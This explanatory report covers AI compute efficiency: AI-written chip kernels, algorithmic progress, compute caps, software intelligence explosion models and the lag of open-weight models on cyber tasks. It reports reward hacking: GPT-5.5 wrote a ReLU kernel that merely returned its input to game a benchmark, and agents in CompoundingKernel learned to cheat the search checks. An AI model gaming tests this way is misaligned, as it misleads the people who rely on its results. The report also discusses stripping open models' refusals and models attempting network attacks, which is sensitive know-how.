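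Companies still spend heavily on this kind of engineering. Gundlach's explanation is that much of it makes larger models possible, for example by spreading them over many chips, and does less to make existing models cheaper.

### What AI systems have gained by rewriting chip code

AI systems have begun to do this work. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes two of its results. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip) 23 percent faster by finding a better way to divide matrices into blocks. Google uses this kernel to train its Gemini models.

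Google DeepMind put the resulting cut in Gemini's training time at 1 percent. The two percentages fit together through a rule known as Amdahl's law. If a kernel takes up a share *f* of the running time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole program speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

A 1 percent saving from a 23 percent faster kernel implies the kernel took up about 5 percent of the total time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

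Benchmarks for kernel writing have produced larger speedup figures, some of them wrong. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models 250 programming problems, ranging from single operations to whole neural networks. Each model made five attempts per problem without seeing any test results, and only its fastest correct kernel counted. Under the usual scoring, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, averaged a 1.43-fold speedup over PyTorch.

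Two flaws in the scoring inflated this result. First, the PyTorch programs ran without a standard acceleration setting that takes one line of code to turn on. Second, the test inputs were never negative. One operation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that just returned its input and appeared to run 374 times faster. With both flaws corrected, GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch, and no other model did better.

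That average slightly understates the models' usefulness. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 52 percent of the single operations and 32 percent of the full networks, and a sensible user would keep those kernels and use PyTorch for the rest.

A long search with testing works far better than five blind attempts. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes an Amazon system that ran more than a thousand Claude Opus 5.5 agents at once on Nvidia's B200 chip. Each agent received one direction to try, sometimes with an existing kernel. It rewrote, compiled and timed the code, and separate programs checked that the results were correct. The system kept every correct kernel, including slow ones, because a slow design sometimes led to the fastest one.

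The kernels ran 4.4 times as fast as an optimised PyTorch baseline across 209 problems, as timed on the benchmark's own machines. The benchmark also gives the speed a perfect kernel would reach, so we can estimate how much faster the agents' kernels could still run.

| Type of problem | Number | Speed-up achieved | Speed-up at the hardware limit | Slack left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 4.0× | about 10× | 2.5× |
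| Several operations combined | 82 | 3.6× | about 10× | 2.8× |
| Low-precision operations | 33 | 9.2× | about 38× | 4.1× |

In the first 15 percent of the running time, the agents made 73 to 85 percent of their total improvement in the benchmark score, depending on the group of problems. They also learned to cheat during the search, and Qu and colleagues had to add checks to catch them. The median kernel is about 7,000 lines long, and the agents write kernels faster than a person can audit them.

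Better models explain only part of the difference between 0.88 and 4.4. The Amazon agents could also test their work, and the B200 is so new that the standard libraries don't yet have fast kernels for many of its operations. Schardl found the same slack when he changed servers. The average also gives every operation equal weight, regardless of how much time it takes in a real training run. A leading developer whose kernels already reach 40 percent utilisation can't gain 4.4-fold from better ones.

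AI-written kernels will probably matter most on chips with immature software. These include China's domestic AI chips, for which programmers have had much less time to write good libraries. An export ban doesn't stop Chinese companies from using AI agents to tune code for these chips.

### When a better algorithm saves no time

Theoretical computer scientists measure an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size of the problem, and a famous improvement on that measure can be worthless in practice. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and for decades researchers assumed the exponent could not go below 2. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted this in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which lowers the exponent to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model found the proof,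 and they then strengthened it.

The saving is a factor of *n*^0.0008. For a list of a billion numbers, that is 1.7 percent. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even these savings depend on each step of the new method being as simple as a step of the old one, which is very unlikely.

Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in AI, has a similar history. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method with an exponent of about 2.81 instead of 3, and theorists have since brought it below 2.4. *A Framework for Practical Parallel Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2014) tested several fast methods, including one with an exponent of 2.775. Some of them beat Intel's library, but Strassen's method was hard to beat for square matrices, and programmers had largely ignored all these methods. We can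 therefore infer little from a new theorem about the compute needed for AI until someone has turned it into code and timed it. The 3SUM result may still lead to better exponents, now that researchers know 2 isn't a barrier.

### Could ordinary processors replace AI chips?

Controls on AI chips would be much less effective if developers could train large models on the general-purpose processors found in every server. In 2019, a group at Rice University seemed to show that this was possible. Their method, SLIDE, used a fast lookup technique to predict which units in a network would respond to a given input, and skipped the calculations for the rest. On a processor with 44 cores, it trained a network 3.5 times faster than an Nvidia V100, then a leading AI chip. In 2021, the group worked with Intel to increase the speedup to as much as sevenfold.

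The test suited the method because the network had to pick relevant products from a catalogue of 670,000, so nearly all the units in its last layer were irrelevant to any one example. Language models do most of their computation in layers where it is harder to know in advance what can be skipped. The processors in the comparison were also no cheaper than the AI chip. The researchers founded a company, ThirdAI, which went on to train models with a few billion parameters on ordinary processors, but leading developers kept buying AI chips. Mixture-of-experts models use a related idea that did succeed. They also skip most of the network, but in large blocks, which AI chips handle well.

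Schardl's tuned code reached 2.7 × 10¹² FLOP per second on the 48-core server, using 64-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers it might have reached twice that, but one data-centre AI chip working at 16 bits is still about 75 times faster. Matching the nine-day training run on 20,000 AI chips would therefore take about 1.5 million such servers, which would be even easier to spot. Intel has since narrowed the gap by adding matrix units like those of AI chips to its server processors, so regulators may find it harder to define an ordinary processor. For now, general-purpose machines matter more for running models than for training them.

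### How little compute a different kind of AI might need

The gains discussed so far come from doing today's calculations faster. Someone might also discover a completely different method that needs far fewer calculations, and people usually cite the human brain as evidence that one exists.

Joseph Carlsmith estimated the brain's computation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. One of his approaches starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times per second on average. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

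He also derived an upper limit from physics. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

A gaming card with 24 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, has a rated speed of about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, which is within Carlsmith's range. Six such cards at full speed would reach his central figure. Byrnes expects that a future brain-like AI could run on about one gaming card, and even learn from scratch on it. He thinks the human cortex uses a fairly simple and general learning method, which let people invent science and technology that evolution never prepared them for. Language models don't use that method, and they need trillions of words to learn, compared with perhaps a few hundred million for a person. If researchers found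 the method, the hardware to run it would already be in millions of homes.

Learning from scratch on one card is harder to believe. Thirty years at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is about 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of what the 70-billion-parameter example model needs, and one card would take about 180 years. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the total is 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as today's largest training runs. Byrnes's prediction can therefore be right only if the brain's useful computation is well below 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or if the learning takes much less experience than a human gets.

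Memory is another difficulty. Storing one bit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 12.5 TB, about 500 times what the card holds. The brain may store much of its information redundantly, in which case a program could need less memory, but nobody knows how much less.

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible at 20 watts, but it doesn't set a lower bound on the computation required. Evolution had to build it from slow cells with little energy, and it serves many purposes that a machine could do without. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person with a tiny fraction of the computation. We can't infer from the brain when people will find comparably efficient software for general intelligence, or whether it will run well on a graphics card.

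The need to store facts sets a firmer limit on how small models of the present kind can be. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured this limit in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024) by training models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Real models usually store less per parameter, because most obscure facts appear only a few times in their training data.

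The limit on how much knowledge each parameter can store has weaknesses as a floor under dangerous capabilities. It applies to memory, which requires few resources, and doesn't show how many parameters reasoning needs. A model can also look up facts instead of storing them. Most importantly, a person with one harmful aim needs knowledge of only one subject. Ten thousand scientific papers of 6,000 words contain about 360 million characters, and English text carries roughly one bit of information per character. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 180 million parameters could in theory store all of the papers word for word and fit on a phone.

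## Whether discovering new efficiency gains itself takes large amounts of compute

Better software weakens hardware controls, but researchers first have to find the improvements, mainly by training models to see which changes help. If this takes thousands of chips, controls on chips also slow the software progress that undermines them, but if a few chips are enough, that progress will continue under almost any controls.

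### What it took to find past improvements

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it and noted the combined speed of the chips used. The table shows five of them. The last column assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as in earlier examples.

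| Improvement | Year | FLOP in the original paper | Time on eight H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2 days |
| Chinchilla correction | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.56 × 10²³ | 1.5 years |
| Multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | 3.8 years |

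Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are ways of doing the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers could check them in a few steps without training a whole model. But some need a lot of hardware for those few steps. For example, a method for splitting a model across hundreds of chips is hard to test on fewer.

Barnett then worked out which innovations researchers could still have developed under strict compute caps. Capping each innovation at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, would have ruled out roughly half of them, as would limiting researchers to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which already have enough chips for this kind of research.

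However, most of the innovations that would have survived are old. All eight from 2024 took more compute than GPT-2, and seven took more than thirty times as much. Excluding the negligible cases, the compute behind each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Eight H100s would need ten years for that many operations, and the server room of 200 chips from earlier examples would need about five months. Barnett accepts that caps at the 2028 level might slow progress.

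The result for eight H100s is also weaker than the one for GPT-2's compute, because Barnett could establish the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations. The hardware is unknown for nine of the eleven that took the most operations. The two caps exclude different innovations, so a government that imposed both would have allowed only about 14 of the 36.

Papers usually leave out most of the experiments that failed, so each innovation took more compute than the published experiments used. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to save compute. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and choose ideas that take less compute to test. Barnett points out that this could steer them towards methods that suit small models, and hardware controls are least able to contain those methods.

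### Whether a small experiment is enough

An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, or turn out to be far more valuable there. The transformer, the largest single source of the progress that Gundlach's team traced, is an example of the latter. One modern chip could repeat all the original transformer experiments in little more than a day, but those experiments couldn't show how large the transformer's advantage would become. Other researchers found that out by training much larger models.

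Small experiments can also mislead. The scaling advice that Chinchilla corrected came from smaller training runs, and finding the mistake took about 2,600 times as much compute as inventing the transformer.

A developer would normally test a promising method at several sizes before using it in a frontier run. Suppose the last test uses 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute of today's largest runs. A cluster of 20,000 chips finishes that test in a day and a half, so it could run the test on ten candidates in about two weeks, while the server room could run it on two or three a year.

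How much this matters depends on the developer's aim. A group that wants only a small model can test methods at the size it will use. It can also learn from Meta's and DeepSeek's detailed public reports which methods they kept in their largest models. A state trying to overtake the frontier gets less of this help, because the leading American companies publish little about their newest methods.

Barnett's conclusion about rival states therefore seems too strong. China could easily repeat any experiment on his list, since the largest would occupy a 20,000-chip cluster for about 13 hours. But export controls limit how many such experiments Chinese companies can run alongside their other work, and so how many ideas they can try in a year. That can slow progress even if they have enough compute for any single innovation.

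### AI systems that improve their own software

This question matters more if AI systems take over the research. A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems find better methods, use them to do more or better research, and so make faster progress on the same chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past progress that this loop could keep accelerating even as new improvements become harder to find. If it did, restricting the number of chips would do little to limit what AI could do.

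Whether this happens depends on a ratio called *r*:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

The inputs are researchers' work and, in some versions, the compute for their experiments. Davidson also describes *r* as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If efficiency doubled every eight months and cumulative research every twelve, *r* would be 1.5.

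The threshold is 1 because improvements get harder to find while the researchers get faster. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling their efficiency doubles the work they do each month. Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the previous one. In the meantime efficiency has doubled *r* times, so the systems work 2^*r* times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

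2 / 2^*r* = 2^(1 − *r*)

times as long as the one before. At *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time and progress is exponential. At *r* = 1.5, a first doubling of 12 months leads to one of 8.5 months and then one of 6. At *r* = 0.5, the next two take 17 and 24 months, and progress fades.

Taken literally, the formula with *r* = 1.5 implies infinite efficiency after about 41 months. Real software would reach limits, such as the number of facts a parameter can store, long before that. An *r* above 1 means that progress speeds up for a while, but it doesn't determine how far progress goes.

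### Whether more researchers can replace chips

The calculation assumes that a million AI researchers could make good use of a fixed number of chips. The contrary view is that researchers learn from experiments that need a lot of compute, so they may end up waiting for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to such an explosion.

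Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let *L* be research labour and *K* the compute for experiments. A standard formula for research output, with equal weight on both, is

output = (½ *L*^ρ + ½ *K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Above σ = 1, labour can replace compute indefinitely, though with some loss. Below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps output. The table shows how much output rises when labour increases and compute stays the same.

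| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× |

Published estimates of σ cover almost this whole range. A growth model in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed σ was 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so research could speed up without more chips. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is about 0 and extra labour alone achieves almost nothing.

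The two models differ in what counts as an experiment. A laboratory with ten times the chips can run ten times as many experiments of a given size. But if its largest models have also grown tenfold, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. The choice between the models therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small runs, which was also the question for Barnett's list. Whitfill and Wu had only patchy data on research compute and wages, and they propose randomised trials to get a better answer.

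If σ is near 0, hardware controls also limit software progress, because even a very large AI workforce would have to wait for chips. But the table assumes that labour and compute limit research equally today. A laboratory with one researcher and a huge cluster would gain a lot from a second researcher even if σ were low, until labour stopped being the scarcer input. Better researchers may also learn more from each experiment, which has the same effect as adding chips.

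*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that AI systems doing research also need chips to run on, and that scarce training compute or data could slow progress too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models only when AI can replace human research labour and leaves most of these constraints to future research, so its results can't settle whether a chip limit would stop the feedback loop.

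### How scale-dependent methods affect r

Scale-dependent methods also complicate estimates of *r*, because part of their measured gain comes from buying more chips. That part would disappear during a software-only explosion, when the stock of chips would stay roughly constant.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks the correction is small. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company records an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold.

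The correction is small because the company compares its methods often. Each method it adopts becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison, so later growth in compute no longer inflates the measured gain from that method. Estimates that compare 2012 with 2023 can be inflated by a decade of growth in compute.

Because *r* is a ratio of growth rates, we have to compare the logarithms of the two gains. In Davidson's example, the correction lowers *r* by about a quarter. That would reduce an *r* of 1.5 to 1.14, still above the threshold of 1, but an *r* of 1.2 to 0.91. A "slightly lower" *r* could therefore change the outcome if the true value is close to 1. Davidson is also guessing at how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the results of training their newer methods at the older scale.

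### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI released data that might show AI-driven research speeding up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, partly to encourage developers to agree on shared safety limits. OpenAI tests each model on the same sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data.

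The measure is log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

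Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models over time. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranges from about 4 to 10 depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the newer pace, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

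Scaling laws predict that loss will fall more and more slowly if compute grows steadily and methods stay the same, so this break needs an explanation. OpenAI plotted loss against dates, but Raschka would have liked to see it plotted against training FLOP, which would help outsiders separate the effect of better methods from the effect of larger runs.

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the break to a backlog of unapplied research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. After solving its pretraining problems, the company could apply all that research at once and then use its spare chips for larger and larger runs. On this account, human research could have produced the break without help from AI.

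The earlier record fits this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, which loss doesn't capture. Because the earlier trend was nearly flat, it could easily become seven times steeper.

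Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokenizer made longer tokens, each would be harder to predict, which would hide some of the early progress and exaggerate the later break. The tokenizer change wouldn't explain a fall among models that share a tokenizer, and Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact.

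Other measurements show a less dramatic change. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a break at the same time. Three METR researchers suggest that benchmark scores also depend on how well a model uses extra output tokens, which can improve while loss hardly changes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

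The backlog best explains the timing and is a reason not to assume the new rate will continue for years. Even if better methods caused the whole fall, that wouldn't show that efficiency research can be done without chips, because OpenAI has far more compute for experiments than almost anyone else.

### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that METR also examined Anthropic's research from the inside and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version of METR's findings, so outsiders can't check how METR assessed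 the supply of chips for experiments.

Faster growth in training compute doesn't seem to have caused the acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR confidently rules it out. Hiring might explain part of the acceleration, since two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in the report named it as a major factor.

Another LessWrong commentator, nostalgebraist, suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's faster progress looks more like the result of adopting large-scale reinforcement learning late than of AI systems speeding up research. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but if AI were the main cause, the speed-up should continue as the systems improve. Another year or two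 of data would help decide between the two explanations.

### How well AI systems choose experiments

A more direct test is whether AI researchers can learn more from the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models and 24 human experts on a set of eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. At least two experts attempted each one.

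The participant, human or AI, only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, carried out all the experiments, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" on that problem was 2.

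Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert attempt. The comparison favoured the humans, because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged the model's runs but used only the best expert attempt on each problem. The leading models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

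The leading models' final scores, which measure how good the end result was regardless of how much compute it took, show no such acceleration. They have doubled at a steady rate, every 14.6 months, since 2023. The models have become much quicker at reaching the level of a good human researcher, but their lead beyond that level has grown more slowly.

For a developer with few chips, a multiplier of 2.3 would be equivalent to running each chip 2.3 times as long. In a large cluster, it wouldn't be equivalent to having 2.3 times as many chips, because TasteVal measures experiments that run one after another. A large cluster can run many experiments at once, but then researchers have fewer chances to learn from one result before planning the next experiment.

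The problems were also small. Forty hours on an H100 provides about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, slightly more than it took to develop the transformer but less than a thousandth of what it took to develop seven of the eight 2024 innovations on Barnett's list. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, easily checked results. A model that excels at these may still need large runs to find out which methods work at the frontier.

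The multiplier also leaves out the compute used to run the AI researcher. A model in TasteVal could generate unlimited tokens within 120 hours, and none of them counted towards its 40 hours of chip time. This hardly matters to a developer who rents one model as an adviser, but a state that wanted thousands of AI researchers on its own hardware would have to divide its chips between running them and running their experiments.

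## How soon dangerous capabilities reach hardware nobody controls

Followers don't have to discover or train anything if someone else publishes the weights of a capable model. Researchers can therefore estimate how soon a dangerous capability will escape hardware controls in two ways. They can measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This lag is a matter of months. They can also project when someone with little compute could train an equivalent model from scratch, which will probably take years.

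### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four months on average between January and late May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and measured the time since the last date when the best model in existence was not significantly better. It tested significance by resampling the benchmark scores many times and recalculating the index. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples.

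That test favors open models. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag grew to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached five months earlier. The lag then keeps growing until someone releases a better open model.

The difference in scores also suggests a lag of more than four months. Open models were 8 points behind on average. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months and 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025, so open models had not been closing the gap.

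The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April, on nine benchmarks in five subjects. Like Epoch AI, it estimated each model's capability and each task's difficulty. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, which means it would have a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

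Britain's AI Security Institute has run its own cyber security tests since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares models on 70 short tasks, ranging from those that need only a general technical background to those that usually require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty.

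AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

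Closed models then improved sharply in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps. By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, and it scored as high as closed models had six to seven months earlier (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

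The newest figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days an open model took to reach an earlier frontier score. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The table shows these results and two others, one from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and one from a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

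| Ability | Open-weight model | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best available each day | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| General | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Visual reasoning | Best tested | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Cyber | Models from January–September 2025 | 2025 | 6–10 months |
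| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

### Why the real lag may be longer

Developers often choose benchmarks that suit their models. V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek reported, but CAISI found it was eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing any results, and some were private. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5, scoring 90 percent to its 96. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

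GLM-5.2 followed the same pattern. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for programming, but it scored significantly lower than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and thinks their developers may tune them harder for the public ones. Epoch's index relies on public scores, so it may understate the gap.

Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, for safety or commercial reasons, so outsiders can't test them. If a company releases a model three months after finishing it, and an open model matches it four months after that, the open model will seem four months behind when it is actually seven. The extra three months give defenders more warning if the company shares the model or its findings with them.

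Other considerations make the lag shorter than it looks. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Closed models also offer less of an advantage to someone planning misuse than the tests suggest. The government testers turned off closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers can't do. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its training to refuse harmful requests, often easily, and its developer can't monitor the user or withdraw the model. An open model that is six months behind may therefore be more useful to a criminal than the newest closed one.

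### Models that run at home

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared frontier models with models small enough to fit on a single gaming graphics card. It set the limit at 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090, assuming 4 bits per parameter. It fitted one line to the best small models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores, then measured the average gap between the lines in months. Small models trailed by 6.3 months on a combined index, a little over 7 months on two sets of knowledge and reasoning questions, and 12.4 months on a leaderboard where users vote for the answers they prefer.

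Small models were improving faster than the frontier on that leaderboard, by 125 points a year compared with 80. But Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use is probably somewhat longer. Epoch AI also calculated its size limits for a model that handles only 8,000 tokens at a time. Recent reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and at that length the larger card could hold a model of only about 25 billion parameters.

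Epoch AI lists no newer edition of this study, but its capability scores allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, is a hosted version of an Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters, which is within the limit for the larger card. It scored 144.9, below the 147.3 that OpenAI's o3 scored in April 2025. That puts it at least ten months behind the frontier, near the upper end of the earlier range. However, this is only one model, and the uncertainty in its score is wide enough to include o3's score.

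The open-weight models with the shortest lags are far too large for a gaming card. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3. Those weights would fill the memory of more than 60 such cards. CAISI ran both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented data-centre chips.

Running K3 slowly from a large server's main memory is much less practical for an agent than for someone with a few questions. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack. At the speeds calculated earlier, the server would need more than three weeks to read that many tokens, or almost four months to write them. An agent rereads much of the same text, so the server could save time by storing its earlier results, but the attempt would still be slow enough to give defenders time to notice and respond.

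Renting chips avoids the delay. AISI estimates that an attempt of that length cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A government could in principle still monitor a rented server. However, a single eight-chip server is far below the threshold in the November export rule, and its owner may not know what a customer is running on it.

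### What open-weight models can do in cyber attacks

In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly ran a small selection of cyber tests on Kimi K3, including a simulated network attack with 32 steps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone directs it to and gives it initial network access.

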